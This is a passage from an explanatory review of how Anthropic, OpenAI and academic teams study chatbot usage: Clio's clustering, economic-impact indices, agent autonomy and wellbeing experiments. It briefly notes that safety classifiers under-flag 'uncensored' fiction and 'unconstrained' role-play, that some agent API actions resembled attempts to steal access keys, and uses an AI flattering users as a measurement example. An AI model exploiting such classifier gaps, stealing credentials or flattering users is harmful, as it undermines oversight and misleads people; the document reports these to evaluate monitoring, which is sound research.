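Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers, the automated systems that flag harmful conversations. Claude gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The exceptions were more useful:

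| Flagged too often | Flagged too rarely |
|---|---|
| Advice on résumés and job applications | Translations of sexually explicit text |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | Requests for an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence (60% flagged) |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | "Unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes (31% flagged) |

Some of the false alarms are easy to explain. A résumé is full of personal information, and so is a request to track someone down. But the comparison treats Claude's concern score as correct, and Claude can be wrong too. When the two measures disagree, staff know where to look, but someone still has to decide which one is mistaken.

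Anthropic reports that Clio's findings led to bans and to changes in the company's safety measures after the computer-use release. There is less evidence that the findings improved its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues list the classifiers' errors and say that such findings can help fix them, but they don't give error rates from before and after a fix. They also don't describe any case in which a finding changed how Anthropic trained Claude.

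Anthropic has since used Clio in pre-release testing. According to the entry *Clio* in an online guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, clusters of real usage informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's task preferences, which was part of an assessment of its welfare. This shows that Anthropic can turn usage data into test material, but it does not show that the data affected the decision to withhold the model.

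### Where the results mislead

Anthropic described the system's faults in most detail in August 2026, after three outside groups had used it for their own studies. One fault comes from facets that force an answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a facet on each user's attitude to running. If someone has only asked for book recommendations, Claude may still answer that the person dislikes running and prefers to sit.

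Such a facet does more damage when it concerns a fault. Suppose researchers asked how Claude had flattered each user. They would get an answer for Rosa's conversation too, perhaps that Claude had called her letter clear and firm. Thousands of these answers would form clusters that suggested flattery was everywhere. Anthropic addresses this by giving Claude an explicit "nothing notable" option, or by using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

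Cluster descriptions also tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions with safety monitoring in mind, and they state a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior. Claude tends to name some problem when asked about harm, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and a researcher might find Rosa's question about her rent under that heading. This bias is useful to staff looking for misuse, who can read the conversation and dismiss a false alarm, but researchers who see only the heading can't do that.

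Cluster size also isn't a good measure of how common something is. Small differences in Claude's wording can spread one topic over several clusters, and two runs on the same conversations will produce different groupings. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, so Rosa's soup would be missing from a count of cooking questions. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends using facets with a fixed set of answers, then clustering to see what kinds of conversations received each answer. Even then, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the harm is rare, the same problem GPT-2 detectors faced.

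Clio's accuracy figures from 2024 apply to facets about the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic warns against citing them for facets about Claude's behavior or a user's emotions. Studies of flattery, dependence or distress rely on facets about behavior and emotions, so each study needs its own validation.

Clio's results depend on how researchers word a question, and researchers cannot check the answers against the conversations. Anthropic says its own staff deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. In one of the outside studies, Anthropic discarded all the answers to one facet because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

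Researchers can test their methods on public conversations, which they are free to read. Before studying about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, Anthropic tried its definitions on a public collection called WildChat and revised them until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. The outside groups also tested their questions on WildChat. Some of those questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because the two sets of conversations are so different.

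### Public chats and OpenAI's classifiers

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of chatbot conversations collected by the Allen Institute for AI and its academic partners. They put two free chatbots online, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but were asked to agree twice that researchers could collect and publish their chats. The first release has just over a million conversations in 68 languages, from about 205,000 internet addresses, dated April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each internet address with a code.

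Anyone can read these conversations, so outsiders can study things that a company might not choose to publish. Zhao and colleagues found that at least one of two automated filters marked 10.5% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. In April and May 2023, the chatbots' replies were marked as toxic more often than the users' messages. The rate for replies then fell sharply, which the researchers attribute mainly to OpenAI's June 27 model update.

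Publishing WildChat's conversations can expose users' private information. *Trust No Bot* (2024) used the dataset to study the personal information that people disclose to chatbots, and noted that the Allen Institute's way of collecting the data might encourage people to use the chatbot for sensitive or forbidden tasks. Visitors had agreed to publication, but the software that removes personal details can miss some, and anyone can download those.

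WildChat's users are also unusual. Many found the chatbots through Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models, or through links on Reddit. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that others may have had little money, lived in countries without access to ChatGPT or wanted to test the model's limits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that WildChat use most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. The later months of WildChat also contained huge numbers of prompts built on identical templates, which suggests that people had connected programs to the free service.

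Different ways of counting produce different results even for the same collection of conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on 1,000 WildChat conversations and found that 6.7% were about coding. Washington Post reporters sorted 458 queries and got 7%, as Willison recounts in *What do people really ask chatbots?*. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and another public collection, coding made up 15% to 25%. The samples differed, and Zhao's figure covers only English, but much of the gap probably comes from how each group defined its categories.

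OpenAI analyzes ChatGPT conversations using categories that its researchers fix in advance. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A program removed personal information, and a language model then assigned the message to a category, such as translation or how-to advice. The model also received the ten preceding messages, since a request like "10 more" is unclear without context. No researcher read any of the messages. The sample excluded users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations and those who reported being under 18.

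Fixed categories make it possible to count the same thing month after month, which is hard to do with Clio's shifting clusters. Chatterji and colleagues, for instance, found that the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, and that only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming. But a classifier with fixed categories would have missed the spam network unless someone had already created a category for it.

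OpenAI's researchers checked their classifiers against human judgment, again on WildChat. A review on the website Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, objects that they used only 149 conversations and that the human judges often disagreed. Hicke and Tomlinson also found disagreement when they asked two people whether a chatbot had completed the user's main task. The two gave the same answer for 62% of the conversations. A model can't do much better on a question like that, because there is no settled answer for it to match.

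Outsiders cannot run a different classifier on ChatGPT's messages or look at the messages that OpenAI's classifiers may have misjudged. Another paper, *How people use ChatGPT*, raises this limitation about company studies in general. OpenAI did publish its classifications of 100,000 WildChat messages, so anyone can see how its classifiers behave on public text. But good results there are only weak evidence that the same classifiers work on ChatGPT, given what happened to the questions that Anthropic's partners tried on WildChat.

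## The Anthropic Economic Index: effects on work

Two months after publishing Clio, Anthropic used it to start the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and public datasets on the work people do with Claude. For the first report, Anthropic (2025) counted the tasks people were already bringing to Claude, rather than surveying workers or forecasting which jobs AI might take over.

### From a conversation to a statistic

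The Index counts tasks because AI tends to help with some parts of a job and not others, and because different jobs share tasks. Radiologists, photographers and security screeners, for example, all look for patterns in images. Anthropic takes its tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 20,000 tasks and the occupations they belong to.

Suppose Tom, who owns a bicycle shop, has a program that adds up the week's sales and keeps crashing. He pastes the program and the error message into Claude, runs the corrected version, and pastes in each new error until the program works. A language model first checks whether the conversation relates to any occupational task, and this one does. Clio then picks the task that best describes Claude's part, which might be correcting errors in a program. Because that is a task for computer programmers, the conversation adds to their total and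 to the total for "computer and mathematical" work.

Claude also classifies how the user and the model worked together. Anthropic counts an exchange as automation if the model does the task. The user either hands the task over completely ("directive") or mostly reports back what happened ("feedback loop"), as Tom did. An exchange counts as augmentation if the model helps the user do the task, for example by refining something with them, explaining something, or checking finished work. If Tom had asked why the program crashed and then fixed it himself, the same task would have counted as augmentation.

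The Index classifies a conversation by the kind of work in it, not by the user's occupation, so a bicycle seller's conversation can count as programming. Anthropic also can't be sure that the user was at work. Because the records end with the conversation, someone who asks for a complete memo and then rewrites half of it will appear under automation. The boundary between automation and augmentation is blurry even within a conversation. Anthropic has since given the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. It classifies this as a feedback loop, which counts as automation, but another reader might say that the user and Claude were refining the email together.

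### Results from 2025 and 2026

The first report covered about a million conversations from free and Pro accounts. Anthropic compared the mix of work in them with the US workforce:

| Type of work | Share of Claude conversations | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| Arts and media | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Office and administrative | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Transportation | 0.3% | 9.1% |

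Augmentation accounted for 57% of conversations and automation for 43%. About 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% had it in three-quarters or more. Use was heaviest in fairly well-paid occupations such as programming and copywriting. It was low at both ends of the pay scale, including among shampooers and obstetricians, who work with their hands.

The 57% describes people chatting with Claude. Companies can also build Claude into their own software through an API, a connection between programs, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of this use was automation. This is partly because when software sends Claude a thousand invoices, no one is there to discuss them. Anthropic's January 2026 report on the Index similarly found that augmentation made up just over half of chats, while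 automation dominated API traffic. By then, the share of jobs with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks had reached 49%, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

Anthropic's newest report, from June 2026, samples conversations every day and includes Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. Earlier reports used seven-day samples, such as February 5 to 12 in *Learning curves* (2026). In the June report, computer and mathematical work fell to roughly 30% of use. Anthropic notes that its early adopters were highly technical and that newer users bring tasks from lower-paid work. This may explain some of the drop, but the change in sampling makes the 30% hard to compare with the earlier figure. The June report gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, so it is unclear whether the earlier 57% figure still holds.

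The Anthropic Economic Index shows that the way people work with Claude depends on the product they use. Claude rated, from 1 to 5, how much the user left to Claude's judgment in each conversation. Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs, averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while in Claude Code the user typically wrote one prompt. A rise in automation could therefore simply mean that people had switched products.

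Anthropic surveyed users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of the respondents' Claude use. One in ten respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing a job above 60%. People who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects, and they reported learning from AI at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that people may report learning even while their skills erode. The sample was also far from typical, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women.

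### Why ChatGPT looks different

In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, published in September 2025, Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Writing was the most common use at work, at 40% of work messages. About two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, far below the 37.2% of Claude conversations that fell under computer and mathematical work.

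Part of the gap arises because Anthropic removed conversations unrelated to any occupational task before calculating its percentages, whereas OpenAI's 4.2% is a share of all messages, including those about recipes and homework. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every programming message had been for work, and work made up only 27% of messages, programming would have been about 16% of work messages. Anthropic's category is also broader than programming, and Anthropic expected coding to be overrepresented because it advertises Claude as a coding model. OpenAI's sample came from consumer accounts, so it missed programmers who used OpenAI's models through coding tools.

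OpenAI and Anthropic also categorize conversations differently. Chatterji and colleagues classified 49% of ChatGPT messages as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11% as "expressing". "Doing" covers any request for ChatGPT to produce something, so it is not equivalent to automation. OpenAI's scheme would count working through ten drafts of a cover letter with a chatbot as "doing", while Anthropic would probably call it augmentation. Neither company's figures describe AI use in general, and a reader who saw only one set could conclude that AI is mainly a programmer's tool or mainly a personal adviser.

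### How much people leave to agents

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studied agents using records from Claude Code and the API. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all of them were about software. The API traffic covered thousands of customers, but the researchers had to judge each action separately because they couldn't reliably link requests into sessions.

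Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in each Claude Code turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it bigger projects.

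New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Code is unusually easy to check, because a person can run it and see whether it works. A lawyer who supervised an agent in the same way might not notice a mistake until much later.

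Of nearly a million actions in the API records, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgments, and when staff checked them, they found that Claude had sometimes seen human involvement where there was none, so the real share is probably below 73%. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). The riskiest groups of actions included what looked like attempts to steal access keys, many of which Anthropic believes were security tests.

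### Agents inside Anthropic

Anthropic can study its own staff much more closely than its customers. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's workforce. They drew on employment records, calendars, internal messages, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study.

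By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio does not measure output, because three agents working side by side for an hour count as three hours, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 points out in *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026). An engineer who kept six agents busy all day would reach 6 to 1 even if five of them produced nothing useful. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

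Measures of output rose too. Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as they had in December 2025, although a change can be any size. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Adopters' code output increased substantially, and colleagues were no more likely to delete or reverse code written by agents than code written by people. This comparison is better evidence than a company-wide total, but engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Someone who started using them at the beginning of a large new project might have written more code anyway.

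Employees became the bottleneck in sessions with agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article on the study, reports that agents waited for a person for about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) connects this to an old finding in safety science that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. Hochstein also notes that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

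The clearest effect on employment was at the entry level. Junior employees fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But 腾讯科技 reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff had tripled as well, a drop from 21% to 14% would still mean twice as many junior employees. The study therefore shows that juniors got a smaller share of new jobs, but not that the number of junior jobs fell.

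Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. It might be, but its employees are unusual even among heavy users of AI. Anthropic's employees expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work in four years, whereas American workers in general expect 28%. Anthropic also builds and sells the agents in the study, and researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its motives for publishing it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026).

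### From use to jobs and wages

Suppose ten programmers each finish their usual work in four-fifths of the time. Their employer could keep all ten and get 25% more software, or keep eight and get the same amount as before. It could also hire more programmers if cheaper software brought in enough new customers. Records of Claude usage might look much the same in each case. The effect on jobs and wages depends on how much more software people want to buy, and researchers need data on employment, pay and output to measure that effect.

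Forecasts based on tasks alone have a poor record. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to measure which jobs companies could move abroad. It identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later employment in most of them had grown at a healthy rate. Anthropic's economists tried to improve on such forecasts with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Observed exposure is far lower than the share that language models could do in theory, which is 94% for computer and mathematical work and 90% for office work.

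The researchers then compared this measure with US labor statistics. Unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, but employers appeared to be hiring fewer young people into those occupations. The drop averaged 14% compared with 2022, though TechInformed notes that it was barely statistically significant and had other possible explanations. Some young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. Those who returned to school wouldn't appear in the unemployment rate, because it counts only people looking for work.

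Other evidence suggests that entry-level hiring has slowed. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), citing a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the US occupations most exposed to AI. For *Working with AI* (November 2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Slower entry-level hiring is now the effect with the most evidence. It is less certain how much of the slowdown is due to AI, and the interviews covered only Claude's customers, who may be ahead of other firms in adopting AI.

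Government statistics cover people and firms that never use Claude, but apparent growth in AI use can partly reflect changes in the survey questions. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) reports that the share of businesses saying they used AI rose sharply when the Census Bureau changed how it asked about it. Anthropic's economists expect their own measure to be most useful while AI's effects are still ambiguous, because a shock as large as the one from COVID-19 would be obvious without a special index.

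### Who uses the findings

Anthropic says its economic data should inform the decisions of workers, employers and policymakers. The company lets outsiders download the Index data and has published a policy framework with proposals for governments, but it is hard to find a law or government program that the Index clearly changed. The Index doesn't determine Anthropic's own public position either. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, reviewed 18 months of its research and saw no significant effect on the US labor market so far. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income (Fortune, 2026). Amodei was talking about the future, so the two statements are compatible, but his warning clearly rests on more than the usage data.

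Anthropic's most visible internal response to these changes has been to set up an early-warning system for jobs at risk and move people into other roles. One product design team wrote short texts for the website, including the greetings on Claude.ai, until AI took over that work. The team then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Managers had begun hiring fewer junior staff months before the workforce study came out, so the study recorded that decision but didn't cause it.

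The agent study comes closest to influencing the model itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask such questions and urges other developers to do the same. It doesn't say the study led to this training, and Claude was already asking the questions when the researchers measured them. The team also advised governments against requiring a person to approve every action, and advised product developers to make agents easier to watch and interrupt. Anthropic says it continues to invest in such controls for Claude Code, but doesn't identify any it added because of the study. The Index reports also don't describe a change to Claude's training or a release decision that followed from their findings.

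## Chatbot use and wellbeing

To find out whether chatbots harm people, researchers have to ask users how they are doing, or change what users do and measure the effects. Three teams have done this on a fairly large scale. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations and an experiment with different versions of the chatbot. In November 2026, a Stanford-led team reported what happened when ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants. Anthropic's wellbeing study followed on December 2.

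The three studies' findings seem to conflict. In the MIT experiment, the type of chatbot made no significant difference, but people who used it more fared worse. The Stanford team found that people became slightly less lonely without AI. Anthropic found that the amount of use hardly mattered.

| | OpenAI and MIT | Stanford-led team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,539 recruited, 981 finished | 625 randomized, 500 finished | 2,192 in March, 624 again in September |
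| Length | 4 weeks | 2 weeks, and a survey 2 weeks later | 6 months |
| What chance decided | Version of ChatGPT and kind of conversation | 14 days or 1 day without AI assistants | Nothing |
| What participants decided | How long they used it beyond 5 minutes a day | Whether they kept to the rules | How, and how much, they used Claude |

### Emotional conversations in ordinary use

OpenAI's half of the 2025 work was observational. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automated graders on more than 3 million conversations. Five checked for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. If any of these gave a positive result, narrower graders checked for particular signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name.

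The researchers focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, expecting voice to draw out more emotion. They studied a random sample of these users and a group of "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most graders in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. For a small number of people, the share was more than half. Emotional use is also rare on Claude. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations were about emotional or psychological needs, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

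Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 responses to a survey. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did had more emotional conversations. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, which was at first the only place voice was available.

Most power users' conversations became less emotional over time or stayed the same, but a few people's became more emotional. The records couldn't show why someone's conversations changed. ChatGPT might have encouraged the change, or it might have come from an event in the person's life, such as a divorce. OpenAI acknowledged in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the post announcing both studies, that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in averages. This is a problem for all three teams, since their main results are averages.

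### Assigning people to a version of ChatGPT

OpenAI worked with MIT on a study of volunteers because it did not want to experiment on its customers' emotions without their knowledge. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave participants special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use these for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text only, a voice with a warm, engaging manner, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a personal topic each day (such as their most treasured memory), an impersonal one (such as how to budget), or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

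Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (use that seems compulsive or unhealthy). In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the version of ChatGPT nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four.

Whichever group they were in, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But the experiment did not randomize how much time people spent with it, so this result is observational, and the loneliness may have come first. The link with problematic use is also partly circular, since someone who can't stop using a chatbot will use it a lot.

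In the results that OpenAI and MIT first announced, Phang and colleagues reported that, among people who had used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This adjustment partly undoes the randomization, because participants tended to spend longer with the voice versions. A person who typed for twenty minutes a day may have been a keener user than one who talked for twenty minutes, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the version. The revised result is therefore more trustworthy, though with around 330 people on each version, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

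Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so the results can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. On average, participants were less lonely and socialized less after four weeks, but both changes might have happened without the chatbot. Fang and colleagues note that people who started out very lonely tended to improve, which is common in repeated surveys because some people who score high at first are having an unusually bad week. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so any effect in the first few days became part of the baseline.

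Attrition is another weakness. About 61% of the people recruited did not finish the study, despite a $100 payment. If people the chatbot upset were more likely to quit, the results from the 981 who finished would understate its harm.

On the ordinary ChatGPT service, most of the graders detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the experiment, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations contained the most emotional cues. The difference on the ordinary service therefore probably came from who chose to use voice and what they wanted to talk about, rather than from voice itself.

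### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, made the comparison that the MIT experiment could not. (This is Dora Zhao's team at Stanford, not the Zhao of WildChat.) They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices. The control group gave up AI for one day, rather than not at all, partly to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

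The participants, who were not people with AI companions, used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. It was the most frequent reason for 84.4% of them, and relationships and personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected.

Loneliness fell further in the group that went without AI for 14 days than in the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference was 0.10 standard deviations of participants' loneliness scores before the experiment. A change of that size would move a person from being lonelier than 50% of participants to being lonelier than about 46%.

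By any of these measures the effect is small, and most people probably wouldn't notice it, though a small shift can still matter when hundreds of millions use the product. The effect is also uncertain. If the longer break made no difference, about 3% of such experiments would still produce a result at least this strong (p = 0.03). The true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. Zhao and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect effects of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found. Surveying people repeatedly made the experiment more sensitive, but estimates tend to be too high when a study only just detects an effect. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing.

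The loneliness result is more believable because people's behavior changed too. Participants in the 14-day group saw others in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and reported more social support. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, while working time stayed about the same. In written answers, 7.7% described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. About 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all, and almost the same share reported an improvement.

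Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace small exchanges of this kind. In a further analysis, people who were socializing more after a week tended to be less lonely at the end of the study. This is a correlation, since the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to socialize. Some people may have socialized more because they already felt better.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was larger, at −0.16. However, the 14-day group reported still spending less time using AI than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. ChatGPT account records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference in use. The 14-day group may have been using other assistants less, or may only have thought they had cut down. Either way, the follow-up does not clearly show whether the benefit lasts once people return to their old habits.

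The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excludes the people who would find it hardest to stop, both those who get a lot out of AI and those who are badly dependent on it. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so those who already suspected it was bad for them might have reported feeling better without it.

Only 14% of the 14-day group dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group, the opposite of what one might expect. Money may explain the difference, because participants could earn $80 for following the rules in the 14-day group but only $5.71 in the control group. The estimates were similar in size after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout. About 19% of those who finished in the 14-day group had used AI at least once when they were supposed to abstain, which would normally make the measured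 effect smaller than the effect of complete abstinence.

### Six months of Claude use

Anthropic followed people for much longer, without changing how they used AI. It combined questionnaires, AI-conducted interviews and records of each person's Claude use, and measured life satisfaction, sense of capability, self-knowledge and relationships. In March, 70% of respondents said their lives were going well or very well, about the same as in a large international survey of the general public, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

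The researchers also scored how deliberately people used AI, which they called intentionality. Most respondents scored well. For example, 86% described their use as a considered choice, and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, though 38% sometimes turned to AI out of habit when they didn't need it. People with higher scores tended to report higher wellbeing on all four measures. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Differences in intentionality could therefore account for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge and about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction.

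Time on Claude.ai, active days and number of conversations had almost no relation to any of the four wellbeing measures. Even the heaviest 1% of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing, but there were few of them. Heavier users of Claude Code were slightly more satisfied with their lives, which could simply reflect higher incomes.

The intentionality finding is weaker than the contrast suggests. Someone who agrees that their AI use is a considered choice will probably also agree that they rely on their own judgment when making decisions, which was one of the statements used to measure self-knowledge. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships held up fairly well, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Anthropic suggests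 that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open it without thinking when they could have asked a friend.

#### The fall in capability

Among the 624 people who answered again in September, average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, equivalent to 9 in every 100 people lowering their score by a full point. It was the only one of the four measures to change significantly. Within it, agreement with a statement about building new skills and knowledge fell most, by 0.12. 虎嗅网 reports that capability fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, three times the average. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) gives the same figure for the statement about new skills alone, but 虎嗅网 is probably right because 0.27 is three times the overall fall of 0.09. Both report the largest fall among the young,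 and 凤凰网 adds that scores barely changed among people aged 35 to 54 and rose slightly among those over 55.

The fall is hard to reconcile with what people said in interviews. Of 535 people who discussed their skills, 80% said they had improved or gained one, while 15% said one had declined. Young people again fared worse, with a quarter of those aged 18 to 24 describing a decline, compared with 7% of those 45 and over. Of 125 descriptions of writing code line by line, 31% were of a new skill, 32% of a skill handed over to AI, and 17% of a skill getting rusty. Anthropic suspects that beginners were gaining access to programming while experienced programmers were practicing less.

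Many of the gains may disappear without AI, because 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on it. People who described a declining skill did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests they may count what AI lets them do as part of their own ability. If so, the capability score is a poor measure of skill, and people's skills could decline considerably before the score changed.

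Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline in reported capability. If anything, people whose use had grown reported slightly higher capability. Another possible explanation is that many young people start a course or a job in September and may feel less competent for a while. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude and no tests of actual skill. Only 28% of the March respondents took part again, and those who had lost interest in Claude or had less time may have been less likely to return.

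### Why the answers differ

Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Anthropic compared people who used Claude a lot with people who used it less. Zhao and colleagues compared people who had AI assistants with people who temporarily didn't. Suppose two office workers used to ask a colleague for help and now ask a chatbot, one twice a day and the other thirty times. Both have stopped going over to the colleague's desk. If that contact is what matters, taking the chatbot away will help both of them, but comparing them with each other will show no difference. This fits the Stanford results, in which the benefit of the break did not depend on how long people normally used AI each day but was greater for those who had had their accounts longer.

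Anthropic's interviews provide slight evidence of the same displacement. Of 578 people who discussed their relationships, 7% said they had begun turning to AI for help instead of other people, though 48% saw no change in their relationships. Ratings of relationships did not change significantly between March and September, but these people were already using Claude in March, so the March ratings would already reflect any contact they had lost by then.

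The MIT result on heavy use is the hardest to reconcile with the other findings. Like Anthropic's result, it concerns time spent using a chatbot, but it points in the opposite direction. Part of the difference is in the outcomes measured, because Anthropic's four wellbeing scores did not include dependence or problematic use, which go with heavy use almost by definition. The participants also differed. Fang and colleagues recruited people online and paid them to chat every day, often about personal topics, whereas much of Claude's use is for work.

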